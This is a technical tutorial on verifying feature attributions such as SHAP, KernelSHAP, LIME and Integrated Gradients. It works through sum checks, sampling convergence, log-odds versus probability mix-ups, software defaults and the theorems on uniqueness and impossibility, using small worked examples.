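# How to check a feature attribution: sums, sampling convergence and agreement with intuition

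## What is a feature attribution, and what could make one wrong?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each input, or feature, of a predictive model contributed to one prediction. For example, a bank's model might take a customer's income, debts and number of children and return the amount the bank could lend. An attribution divides the credit for that amount among the three features, with a negative number for any feature that lowered it. Analysts want attributions because the most accurate models, often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, are too complicated to interpret directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the most widely used method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg (2025) reports that their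 paper had more than 29,000 citations.

For a real model, usually nobody knows the right division in advance, so analysts instead compare the sum of the attributions with the prediction, check whether the numbers settle as the software samples more subsets of features, and ask whether the result agrees with what informed people expect.

### Coalitions and the value function

Suppose we want to explain the prediction f(x) that a model f makes for an input x with d features. Many methods compare the model's output with and without a feature. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 existing methods in this way and traces their differences to three choices: how a method removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. A *coalition* S is the subset of features that the analyst treats as present while treating the others as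 absent.

Removal poses a practical problem, since most models cannot run with an input missing. The analyst has to settle on a *value function*, v(S), which gives the model output for each coalition. A common recipe keeps the values of x for the features in S, fills in the absent features from other rows of data, and averages the resulting outputs. Those other rows are the *background data*. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write this recipe as

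v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_R) )

where R is the set of absent features, X_R stands for their values in a randomly drawn row, and E is the average over such rows.

The function v returns the model's prediction when every feature is present and the *base value*, v(∅), when none is. Under this recipe, the base value is the model's average output over the background data. Suppose the bank's model returns 20,000 dollars on average for the background customers and 26,000 for the customer in question. The attributions then sum to the difference, 6,000 dollars. The property that the base value plus the attributions equals the prediction is called *local accuracy*, and also efficiency, completeness or additivity.

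An analyst can also fill the gaps from a single reference input, or average only over cases that match x on the features present. The latter gives a conditional value function, while the recipe above gives a marginal one. The most common SHAP software uses the marginal version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from their survey of the field that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, and that in methods built on the Shapley value, the choice of v often has the largest consequences.

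### The Shapley value, worked by hand

Once v is in place, the remaining problem is an old one in game theory: how to divide the proceeds of joint work when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. Lloyd Shapley's solution of 1953 gives feature i the amount

φ_i = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference on the right is the *marginal contribution* of i to S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random ordering of all the features, exactly the members of S come before i. The *Shapley value* is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which features can join.

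An example that Lundberg and Lee used in a user study is small enough to calculate in full. Three men answer questions, and together they receive one dollar for each question that the best of them got right. The first man got 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so the payment is 5 dollars. Treat the men as features and let v(S) be the best score in S, with v(∅) = 0. There are six orders of joining:

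| Order of joining | First man adds | Second man adds | Third man adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First, third, second | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, first, third | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Second, third, first | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Third, first, second | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Third, second, first | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The formula gives the same 3 for the first man without listing the orders: 1/3 × 5 for joining nobody, 1/6 × 1 for joining the second man, 1/6 × 5 for joining the third, and 1/3 × 1 for joining both. Either of the first two men could have earned the first four dollars, so they split that money equally. Only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar, so he gets it.

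Three features make 8 coalitions, but twenty make about a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at roughly twenty features. Beyond that, software has to estimate, except for tree-based models, where a method called TreeSHAP uses the model's structure to get exact values quickly.

### Four other ways to produce the numbers

*Leave-one-out* removes one feature from the full input and records how much the output falls. In the example, the first man gets 1 because the payment would drop to 4 without him, and the other two get 0.

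*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME switches off random subsets of features, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients, for a small number of selected features, are the attributions. They are not generally Shapley values, because LIME weights the altered inputs by a rule of thumb.

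*KernelSHAP* keeps the regression but changes the weights. A coalition of size s gets the weight (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ), where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. This weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the software forces the fit to be exact at those two points. The regression returns the Shapley values if it is fitted to every coalition, but in practice analysts fit it to a sample.

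*Integrated Gradients*, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), follows a straight line from a baseline input to x. For each feature, it averages the model's slope along the line and multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline to x. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the slope may not exist everywhere for neural networks that contain maximum functions. The payment to the three men is also a maximum, but on the line from scores of 0, 0, 0 to scores of 5, 4, 0, the first man has the highest score at every point after the start, so the method attributes the whole 5 to him.

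So the same payment can be split as 3, 2 and 0, as 1, 0 and 0, or as 5, 0 and 0, all without an arithmetic mistake.

### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee gave a reason of principle for preferring the Shapley values. They considered every explanation that takes the form of a base value plus one term for each feature present, and they asked for three properties:

- local accuracy: the terms add up to the prediction;
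- missingness: a feature that is already missing from the original input gets zero;
- monotonicity, which the paper calls "consistency": if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall.

Only the Shapley values, according to their theorem, have all three.

The theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", which means for a value function that the analyst has already chosen. A different value function leads to a different set of Shapley values, which is also unique for that function, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two sets.

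The uniqueness claim also needs a correction. Van Batenburg and an online comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, both construct attributions that have the three properties but are not Shapley values. They pick one fixed order and give each feature its marginal contribution in that order. If the second man always joins first and the first man next, the attributions are 1, 4 and 0. These add up to 5, and the rule is monotone because each attribution is a single marginal contribution and cannot fall unless that contribution does. But the rule lacks *symmetry*, the requirement that two features with equal contributions to every coalition get equal attributions. In van Batenburg's test case, two interchangeable features produce 1 each alone and 3 together. The fixed order gives them 2 and 1, while the Shapley formula gives them 1.5 each. Lundberg and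 Lee had believed that symmetry followed from their other properties. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the only solution if symmetry is added as a fourth requirement and the other conditions are restricted to features present in the input.

Symmetry is a reasonable default, but it can be disputed in some settings. The online comment gives an invented COVID-19 screening example in which an analyst's estimate of infection rises from 10 per cent to 98 per cent after learning that the patient has no cough, a fever and a positive swab. Averaged over all six orders in which the analyst could learn these findings, the fever adds about 7 percentage points. If the swab always comes last, which is closer to how clinics work, the fever adds 10 points, and this is the figure someone would want when deciding whether temperature checks are worth doing.

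### Three meanings of "consistency"

Lundberg and Lee use the name "consistency" for an axiom that compares two models. "Monotonicity" is a safer name, because the same literature also uses "consistency" in two unrelated senses. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the correct value as the sample grows. Covert and Lee prove that KernelSHAP is consistent in this sense, but one run on a few hundred coalitions can still be some way off. Lundberg and Lee also write of "consistency with human intuition", meaning that attributions match the explanations given by people who understand the model.

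None of these implies the others. For example, leave-one-out is monotone because each of its attributions is a marginal contribution to the full input. But it assigns zero to a man who answered four questions correctly, which few people would find intuitive.

### Four sources of error

The simplest way for an attribution to be wrong is a software error, where the code does not compute what its author intended. For example, a programmer might copy the Shapley formula from the 2017 paper's uniqueness theorem, which contains a misprint. The paper's authors have since acknowledged the misprint in an errata document, and an earlier formula in the same paper has the right weights. Van Batenburg applied the misprinted formula to a case in which two features together raise the output from 0 to 2, and got 1/2 for each feature, a total of 1 instead of 2. A programmer who had copied that formula would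 find the mistake by adding up the attributions. The sum check is meant to catch errors of this kind.

An attribution can also be wrong because the sample is too small, even when the code is right. Suppose an analyst estimates the three men's shares from two random orders, and the second man happens to come first in both. The estimate is 1, 4 and 0, so the man with the best score appears to have contributed less than the only other man who scored. Another pair of orders could give 5, 0 and 0. To check for this error, the analyst tests sampling convergence by drawing more coalitions, or repeating the run, and seeing whether the numbers change.

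A feature attribution can be wrong for the user's question even when the code is correct and the sample is large enough, because the value function may suit a different question. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, at an input where both equal 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct for their baselines. The choice of output matters as much. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the sign of an attribution and which feature ranks first can change depending on whether the analyst explains a model's probability, its log-odds or its yes-or-no decision.

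*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a harder case, in which the model multiplies d independent features that each average zero. Every coalition except the full one then has value zero, so each feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its own value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Yet raising the second feature by 0.1 doubles the prediction, while raising the first by the same amount increases it by only 1%. A user can't learn from these attributions which change would matter most, even though they are correct Shapley values.

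Checking the sum and sampling more coalitions cannot reveal a mismatch like this, because neither tests the value function. Of the three checks, only comparing the attribution with people's intuition might reveal it, and only if those people have the user's question in mind.

The last source of error is the model itself, which can be wrong about the world even when the attribution describes it correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained such a model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which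 highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

None of the three checks is meant to find faults in the model. Agreement with intuition can fail when the model is faulty, because people expect a wolf detector to use the part of the image that shows the wolf, but it fails the same way when the explanation is faulty. If the detector relies on snow and the attribution correctly shows this, an analyst who rejects the attribution because snow isn't part of a wolf discards a correct explanation and keeps a bad classifier.

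## Do the attributions sum to the prediction?

The sum check takes one subtraction. The *additivity gap* is the part of the prediction that the base value and the attributions fail to account for:

gap = f(x) − v(∅) − (φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_d)

Local accuracy means that the attributions sum exactly to the prediction minus the base value. Suppose that, for the bank's customer, the software attributes 7,400 dollars to income, −1,900 to debts and 480 to the number of children. These add up to 5,980, but the prediction is 6,000 above the base value, so the gap is 20 dollars. Whether this gap matters depends on the attribution method, because many methods don't guarantee an exact sum.

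### Running the check

The analyst first identifies which output the attributions explain, such as a probability or the score that the model converts to a probability. If a classifier has several classes, the base value, the attributions and the prediction must all be for the same class.

The base value should come from the explanation software, not from a fresh calculation, because the software may have used only part of the background data. Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, a manual page for the Alibi explanation library, describes an automatic setting that cuts the background data to 1,000 rows. The average prediction over the full data will then differ slightly from the explainer's base value, and an analyst who uses the full average will see a small gap between the sum and the prediction on every row.

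After summing and subtracting, the analyst needs a tolerance for any remaining gap. A sensible scale is the distance between the prediction and the base value, since the attributions should sum to that amount. In the bank example, the gap of 20 is 0.3 per cent of the 6,000 distance. Dividing by the whole prediction would give 0.08 per cent, which looks better only because the average loan is large. If the prediction is close to the base value, dividing by the distance between them becomes useless, and the analyst can divide by the sum of the attributions' absolute values instead.

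### What a gap reveals about each method

| Method | Gap when the code is correct | Likely cause of a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, whole sampled orderings, TreeSHAP | Rounding error only | A bug, or a mismatch in data, model or units |
| Shapley sampling, one feature at a time | Shrinks as the sample grows | Too few samples |
| Integrated Gradients | Shrinks as the number of steps grows | Too few steps |
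| LIME | Can be any size | A linear model that fits badly at x |
| Leave-one-out | Can be any size | Features whose effects overlap or combine |

KernelSHAP's regression must fit the empty and full coalitions exactly. *Shapley Values* (2025) writes this as two constraints: φ_0 = v(∅), and φ_0 plus the attributions equals the prediction. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the constraints still apply when KernelSHAP fits the regression to only a sample of the other 2^d − 2 coalitions. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. For the three men, the software would fix the base value at 0, estimate the first two shares, and subtract them from 5 to get the third.

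The total is therefore correct whether the software samples ten coalitions or ten thousand. When KernelSHAP's total doesn't match the prediction, usually either the analyst looked up a different prediction from the one the software explained, or the model returns a different output each time it runs.

Methods that sample whole orderings get the same guarantee from arithmetic. If the second man joins first, then the first man, then the third, their marginal contributions are

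(4 − 0) + (5 − 4) + (5 − 5) = 5

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the attributions sum to the last value minus the base value. Every ordering gives the same total, and so does the average over any number of orderings.

The guarantee no longer holds if the software samples separately for each feature, as in the older method that Lundberg and Lee call Shapley sampling values. Suppose the first and second men each come first in the orderings drawn for them. Their estimates are 5 and 4, the third man's is 0, and the total is 9 instead of 5. The gap of −4 is sampling error, and it should shrink as the software draws more orderings.

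SHAP's SamplingExplainer extends this method. According to the SHAP documentation, each row of its output sums to the difference between the prediction and the base value. Separately estimated attributions would rarely sum to exactly that difference, so the software probably corrects them after sampling, although the documentation doesn't describe a correction. A user can check by setting the number of samples very low. If the gap stays at zero while the attributions vary widely from run to run, the software is correcting the sum, and the gap can't be used to measure sampling error.

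### Integrated Gradients and the number of steps

Integrated Gradients attributions sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs at x and at the baseline only if they are computed from the true average gradient along the line between the two points. In practice, the software estimates that average from a limited number of points, so the gap between the sum and the difference in outputs measures numerical error.

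The tutorial *Integrated Gradients* for Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, uses a model small enough to check by hand. For inputs that are zero or positive, the model returns x_1 − 1 − x_2 if that number is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Along the line from the baseline to the input, the output stays at 0 until the halfway point and then rises. Both features have a slope of 0 over the first half of the line. Over the second half, the slope is 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. The attributions are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, which sum to 1, the difference between the two outputs.

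Suppose the software samples only five points, at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the way. Three of the five lie past the halfway point, so it estimates attributions of 1.8 and −0.6. These sum to 1.2, and the gap is −0.2. With 51 evenly spaced points, the gap shrinks to about −0.02.

Captum can return this error, which it calls the *convergence delta*, alongside the attributions. The Captum reference page defines it as the difference between the approximated and the true total, so it has the opposite sign to the additivity gap. By default Captum uses 50 points, which it places by a more efficient rule than even spacing, and the delta in the example above is about 0.00001. Across different models, more steps do not always mean a smaller error. In another of the tutorial's examples, with 100 steps, attributions of 3.3428 and −1.3371 sum to 2.0057, although the output rises by exactly 2.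 The output in that example starts to rise a third of the way along the line, where the errors cancel less completely than at the halfway point.

An error of 0.3 per cent will rarely matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent, and recommends more steps if it is still off. *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's package description, recommends the same for a large delta and warns that some of the library's algorithms don't return one.

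### Methods that make no promise

Leave-one-out's attributions for the three men, 1, 0 and 0, sum to 1 instead of 5, so the gap is 4 dollars. Removing one man at a time never reveals the four dollars that either of the first two could have earned. The gap can also be negative. If two features produce 1 each alone and 3 together, removing either one lowers the output by 2, and the attributions sum to 4. If every feature's effect is independent of the others, leave-one-out's attributions sum exactly to the prediction, so the gap is a rough sign of how much the features interact, not evidence of a bug.

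LIME's sum is harder to check because its linear model has its own starting point. Aas, Jullum and Loeland (2021) describe LIME's values as adding up to the difference between the prediction and a local average over similar cases, while Shapley values start from the global average. SHAP's base value is therefore the wrong starting point for checking LIME's numbers.

Even with the right starting point, the attributions may not sum to the prediction. For example, a LIME-style regression on all eight coalitions of the three men, with a weight that halves for each absent man, gives coefficients of 2.33, 1.33 and 0 and an intercept of 1.78. These add up to 5.44, but the full group earned 5. The regression need not match the prediction exactly, because that is only one of the eight points it fits. For LIME, the gap is the linear model's error on the prediction it is supposed to explain, which is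 worth knowing even when the code has no bugs.

### The commonest false alarm

Many failed checks come from comparing numbers on two different scales. A classifier often calculates the *log-odds* of an outcome, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts them to a probability p at the end. Suppose the base value is −1 and the attributions sum to 2, all in log-odds. The total is 1, and the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731

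Subtracting the attribution total of 1 from the model's reported probability of 0.731 gives a gap of −0.269, even though every number is correct.

The mistake is easy to make because the default units depend on the model's library. According to its documentation, SHAP's tree explainer works in log-odds by default for classifiers from the XGBoost library, but in probabilities for random forests from the scikit-learn library. The same code for checking the sum can therefore pass for one model and appear to fail for another.

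The conversion to a probability must come after the sum. If the two attributions behind the total were 1.5 and 0.5, converting them separately would give 0.818 and 0.622, which add up to more than 1. The order also matters for averages. If the background data had only two rows, with log-odds of −3 and 1, the average would be −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.269. But the two rows' probabilities are 0.047 and 0.731, and their average is 0.389, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.45. DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the documentation of a commercial platform, defines the base value as the log-odds of the average probability. An analyst who assumed it was the average of the log-odds would see a gap of about 0.55 in this example, even with correct attributions.

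SHAP's tree explainer can compute attributions directly in probability units if it is given background data. Seldon's manual also describes an approximate way to convert existing log-odds attributions, which is to multiply each one by the slope, at the base value, of the curve that converts log-odds to probability. At a base value of −1, the slope is 0.197, so attributions that total 2 become 0.393. Adding these to the base probability of 0.269 gives 0.662, which is 0.069 below the model's actual prediction of 0.731.

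DataRobot lists further adjustments that can make the reported prediction differ from the sum. A model may add a fixed offset before the conversion, apply an exposure term after it, or cap its predictions. For example, if a model raises all negative predictions to zero, a customer's total of −3 will differ from the prediction by 3. The analyst has to apply the same adjustments to the sum before comparing it with the prediction.

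### Checks built into the software

SHAP's tree explainer runs the sum check by default, through an option called *check_additivity*, but only when it explains the model's raw output, or margin. A user who asks for probabilities has to do the subtraction by hand.

When the check fails, the program stops with an error that begins "Additivity check failed in TreeExplainer!" The rest of the message is advice to make sure that the data matrix has the same shape as the training data and, if it does, to report the failure to the developers. The shape is often correct. In *error getting prediction explanation using shap values when using scikit learn*, a question on a data-science forum, a user had trained a random forest on text inside a scikit-learn pipeline, which prepares the data and then passes it to the model. The user ran a new text through the pipeline's preparation steps before explaining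 its prediction, so the columns should have matched, but the check still failed.

Setting *check_additivity* to false suppresses the error but leaves the gap. The user should at least calculate the size of the gap first.

Sometimes the check itself is at fault. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list two fixes to the check in version 0.47.1, from March 2025. One was for tolerances that were too tight, and the other was for an integer overflow, in which a number grows past the largest value that 32 bits can hold. Tight tolerances cause trouble because rounding error grows with the size of the prediction. A test of the tree explainer that Snyk, a software-security company, reproduces on its site requires every gap to stay below 0.000001. That limit is reasonable for the test's own data, where the outputs lie between 0 and 1, but it would be far too strict for the bank's loan of 26,000 dollars, since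 neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.002 apart.

In an older example, this check revealed a real discrepancy. Alibi's tutorial notebook *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* explains an XGBoost model's predictions for 2,560 people in a census dataset. For 2,557 of them, the base value plus the attributions differed from the prediction by 0.5. KernelSHAP's base value for the same model matched the average prediction over the background data, but the tree explainer's differed by exactly 0.5 because it included the initial score from which XGBoost started training. The attributions themselves were close to KernelSHAP's. Across 500 people, none differed by more than 0.15, and the features ranked in the same order. The notebook doesn't explain the gaps for the other three people, which were 0.36, 0.58 and 0.84.

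The starting score caused another error years later. SHAP 0.52.0, released in May 2026, fixed how its GPU version handled starting scores for models with several classes. The mishandling had made the sums wrong.

### Diagnosing a failed check

It helps to calculate the gap for many rows before changing anything. If the gap is the same for every row, as it was for nearly all rows in the Alibi notebook, the base value is probably wrong. Lundberg and Lee's paper contains this error for linear models. It correctly gives each feature's attribution as its weight times its distance from its average, but it gives the model's constant term as the base value. For the model 2x + 3, with x equal to 5 and an average x of 4, the attribution is 2 and the paper's base value is 3. These sum to 5, but the model returns 13. The gap is 8 for every row because the base value should be the average prediction,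 which is 11.

If the attributions don't sum to the prediction on most rows, and the gap varies from row to row, the more likely causes are the data, the model version or the scale. If only a few rows have a gap, the cause is more likely to be missing values or rounding at a split in a tree. The list below starts with the explanations that are common and quick to check.

1. **Data shape.** Check that the columns are the ones the model was trained on, in the same order, and that the predictions and attributions cover the same rows in the same order. If only the order of the rows differs, the gaps will add up to zero over the whole dataset even though individual rows fail.
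2. **Preprocessing.** Pass the exact matrix that the explainer received to the model's own prediction function. If the answer differs from the prediction on record, the explainer received data that someone had scaled or encoded differently.
3. **Model version.** Build a new explainer from the model that made the prediction. An explainer that predates the latest retraining still describes the old trees. SHAP also lets users limit the number of trees, and an explanation of the first 100 trees will not add up to a prediction from 300.
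4. **Output scale.** Convert the sum, not the separate attributions, and then apply any offset, exposure term or cap.
5. **Missing values.** Repeat the check on rows with no missing entries. XGBoost's trees send a missing value down a default branch, and the explainer must take the same branch. SHAP's developers fixed errors with missing data for scikit-learn's tree models in March 2025, and for XGBoost models on graphics cards in May 2026.
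6. **Numerical precision.** Compare the gap with the rounding error that is normal for numbers of that size, and look closely at rows where a feature lies almost exactly on a split.

Differences in numerical precision can cause large gaps as well as tiny ones. tidypredict's *float precision*, a guide for people who run tree models in databases, explains that XGBoost stores numbers in 32 bits while many other systems use 64, so a value close to a split may go left in one system and right in the other. *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* explains that scikit-learn rounds each input to 32 bits before comparing it with the threshold, while ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, compares two numbers of the same type. Suppose the threshold and the input are both 0.1 in 64 bits. Without rounding, they are equal and the row goes left. Rounding the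 input to 32 bits raises it to 0.1000000015, so the row goes right. If the model and the explainer send the row to different leaves in this way, the gap is the difference between the leaves' values, which can be as large as any effect in the model. If the gap disappears when both receive 32-bit inputs, rounding at a split was the cause.

If a gap remains after all six steps, the explainer probably has a defect. Running KernelSHAP on a few of the failing rows with the same background data will show whether the attributions are wrong or only the base value is.

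## Can attributions sum correctly and still be wrong?

Attributions can sum correctly and still be wrong because the sum check is a single equation with one unknown per feature. If the software returns φ_i + e_i instead of the correct value φ_i for each feature i, the total changes by e_1 + e_2 + … + e_d. When these errors add up to zero, the additivity gap is the same as for the correct attributions.

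Suppose the correct attributions for the bank's customer are 7,400 dollars for income, −1,900 for debts and 500 for the number of children, and a program swaps the labels for income and debts. The attributions still sum to 6,000 dollars, but the customer now reads that debts raised the loan by 7,400 dollars and income lowered it by 1,900.

KernelSHAP forces the attributions to sum to the correct total, so its sampling error never changes the sum. If one feature gets too much, the others together get too little by the same amount.

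### Two coalitions and three men

Suppose an analyst runs KernelSHAP on the three men but samples only one coalition, the first man alone, and its complement, the second and third men together. The first man alone earns 5 dollars, and the other two earn 4. Both coalitions have the same weight, so the regression minimises

(φ_1 − 5)² + (φ_2 + φ_3 − 4)²

subject to φ_1 + φ_2 + φ_3 = 5. Replacing φ_2 + φ_3 with 5 − φ_1 turns the second term into (1 − φ_1)², and the total is smallest when φ_1 lies halfway between 1 and 5. The first man therefore gets exactly 3, which happens to be his Shapley value.

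The other two men share the remaining 2 dollars, but the sample doesn't determine how, because they are always both present or both absent. Shares of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 10 and −8 fit the data equally well. In such cases, many solvers choose the solution with the smallest sum of squares, known as the *minimum-norm* solution, which here is 3, 1 and 1. The third man, who got no questions right, then receives as much as the second, who got four right. The result is even worse if the software first uses the constraint to eliminate the third man's share, as Lundberg and Lee suggest, because the minimum-norm solution then gives the second man 0 and leaves 2 for the third.

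Adding one more pair of coalitions, the second man alone and the other two together, produces the correct 3, 2 and 0. With d features, the regression needs at least d − 1 such pairs to have a unique answer, but its attributions sum to the prediction even with only one pair.

### Saabas values for trees

Ando Saabas proposed a quick way to explain a decision tree's prediction. The software follows the customer's path from the top of the tree to a leaf and credits the change in the average prediction at each split to the feature used there. These changes add up to the prediction minus the overall average, for the same reason that marginal contributions along a single ordering do. But the tree's structure determines the ordering, and a small change in the model can reverse it.

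Consider two loan models that use only whether a customer has a job and whether the customer has savings, with all four combinations equally common:

| Customer has | First model lends | Second model lends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A job only | 0 | 0 |
| Savings only | 0 | 2,000 |
| Both | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose the first tree splits on the job first. For a customer with both a job and savings, the average goes from 2,000 to 4,000 and then to 8,000 dollars, so the job gets 2,000 and savings get 4,000. The second model lends an extra 2,000 dollars to everyone with savings, so its tree splits on savings first. For the same customer, the average goes from 3,000 to 6,000 and then to 10,000, so savings get 3,000.

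Savings contribute more to every coalition in the second model, yet their attribution falls from 4,000 to 3,000. This violates monotonicity, although both sums are exact. The Shapley value of savings rises from 3,000 to 4,000. SHAP's tree explainer can also produce Saabas values through its *approximate* option, so an analyst who turns it on for speed loses monotonicity, and checking the sum won't reveal this.

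### A default that keeps only ten features

KernelSHAP's software can also discard features before it fits the final regression. According to SHAP's documentation, the *l1_reg* setting controls this step, and its default since version 0.47.0 has been *num_features(10)*, which keeps only the top ten features. In a model with more than ten, the rest get attributions of zero. The attributions still sum to the prediction minus the base value, because the regression assigns the discarded features' contributions to the remaining ones.

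Suppose twenty features each add exactly 1 to the prediction. With the default setting, ten of them get about 2 each and the other ten get 0, so the total is still 20. An analyst checking whether a customer's age affected the loan decision could easily read a 0 for age as proof that it didn't.

More sampling does not help. The previous default, *auto*, selected features only when the software had evaluated less than 20 per cent of the possible coalitions, but the new default has no such condition in the documentation. With eleven features, the automatic budget of 2 × 11 + 2,048 = 2,070 evaluations covers all 2,046 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. The software can therefore have enough evaluations for exact Shapley values and still set one feature to zero.

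If a row has exactly ten non-zero attributions, this default is probably in effect. To keep every feature, the user can put the model's number of features in the brackets, for example *num_features(20)* for a model with 20 features.

### Tests that look at individual features

An analyst can catch some errors that cancel in the sum by testing features whose correct attributions are known. The simplest test is to add a column of random numbers to the data and wrap the model in a function that drops the column before predicting. The column never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero. The third man also has no effect, so his 1 dollar shows that the 3, 1, 1 result is wrong.

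The random column should be independent of the real features, because under a conditional value function, a column that correlates with income carries information about income and correctly gets a share of the credit. For methods that sample whole orderings, passing the test is no evidence that the sample was large enough, because they give the random column exactly zero even after one ordering.

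A symmetry test compares the attributions of two features that are interchangeable in the model. For example, the analyst can replace income with two identical columns and have the model use their average. If the columns also match in the background data, their attributions should be equal. In the first loan model, the job and savings are already interchangeable, so the Saabas values fail the test because they differ (2,000 and 4,000).

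Full enumeration is the strongest of these tests. The analyst applies the Shapley formula to every coalition and compares the result with the software's answer, feature by feature. With ten features there are only 1,024 coalitions. For a larger model, the analyst can hold all but ten features at the customer's values and run both calculations on the other ten. Both calculations must use the same background rows and the same model output.

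| Source of error | Feature with no effect | Interchangeable features | Full enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with too few coalitions | Usually fails | Fails if the sample separates the two unevenly | Fails |
| Saabas values | Pass, because the tree never splits on the feature | Usually fail | Usually fail |
| Default of ten features | Passes, because zero is the right answer | Fails if only one of the two survives | Passes with ten features or fewer |

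An analyst who enumerates ten features will never trigger the default in the last entry, so a test of that setting needs at least eleven.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, ran a large enumeration test. They trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features, calculated exact Shapley values for all 3,200 possible inputs, and compared them with SHAP's output. The values essentially never matched, so they compared how the two calculations ranked the features. SHAP put every pair of features in the right order for only 113 inputs (3.5 per cent), and put more than eight pairs in the wrong order for about 30 per cent of inputs.

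They concluded that SHAP is flawed as a measure of feature importance. But the counts don't measure how large the errors were. SHAP used a random sample of inputs, which only approximates the uniform distribution used for the exact values. A small difference is enough to swap the ranking of two features with nearly equal attributions.

### The tests on SurrogateSHAP

In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) ran both the no-effect test and the sum check. Their method divides credit among the people or organisations that supplied an image generator's training images. It fits decision trees to the values of sampled coalitions, then runs TreeSHAP on those trees.

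To test it, they built artificial games with 10 or 11 players, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. In the simplest game, each player adds a fixed random amount. Another game passes the total through a curve that flattens near −3 and 3. The hardest also includes bonuses and penalties for particular pairs of players and a bonus for one group of three. The researchers then added a player who contributes nothing.

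That player's attribution moved towards zero, the correct answer, as the number of sampled coalitions grew, and was smallest at 1,024. The additivity gap stayed below 0.006 throughout because every sample included the empty and full coalitions. TreeSHAP's attributions sum to the difference between the trees' outputs for those two coalitions, both of which were in the training data, but each player's share also depends on how well the trees predict all the other coalitions.

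KernelSHAP is an even clearer case, because its gap is zero by construction. In the hardest game, with 512 coalitions, its attributions had an overall error of about 8.5 per cent of the size of the correct ones, compared with about 1 per cent for SurrogateSHAP. In the simplest game, KernelSHAP had only rounding error.

### The impossibility theorem

Passing every test so far shows only that the numbers are the right Shapley values for the chosen value function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) argues that even exact values can mislead a user who wants to know how the model behaves near x, for example, whether a slightly higher income would increase the loan.

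The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if it has local accuracy. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose two models set loan amounts using only income. For a customer who earns 50,000 dollars, both output a loan of 26,000, and both average 20,000 over the background data. Just above an income of 50,000, the loan amount rises with income in one model and falls in the other. By completeness, income's attribution is 6,000 in both models, so a user who sees only that number can't tell which model the bank uses.

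The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near x and any attribution, some model has both, because changing the model's output far from x shifts the base value without affecting its behaviour near x. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features.

Now suppose the user has to decide from the attributions whether the output rises or falls with income. Let p be the probability of a correct answer for the hardest rising model, and q the same probability for the hardest falling model. The theorem states that

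p + q ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin already achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

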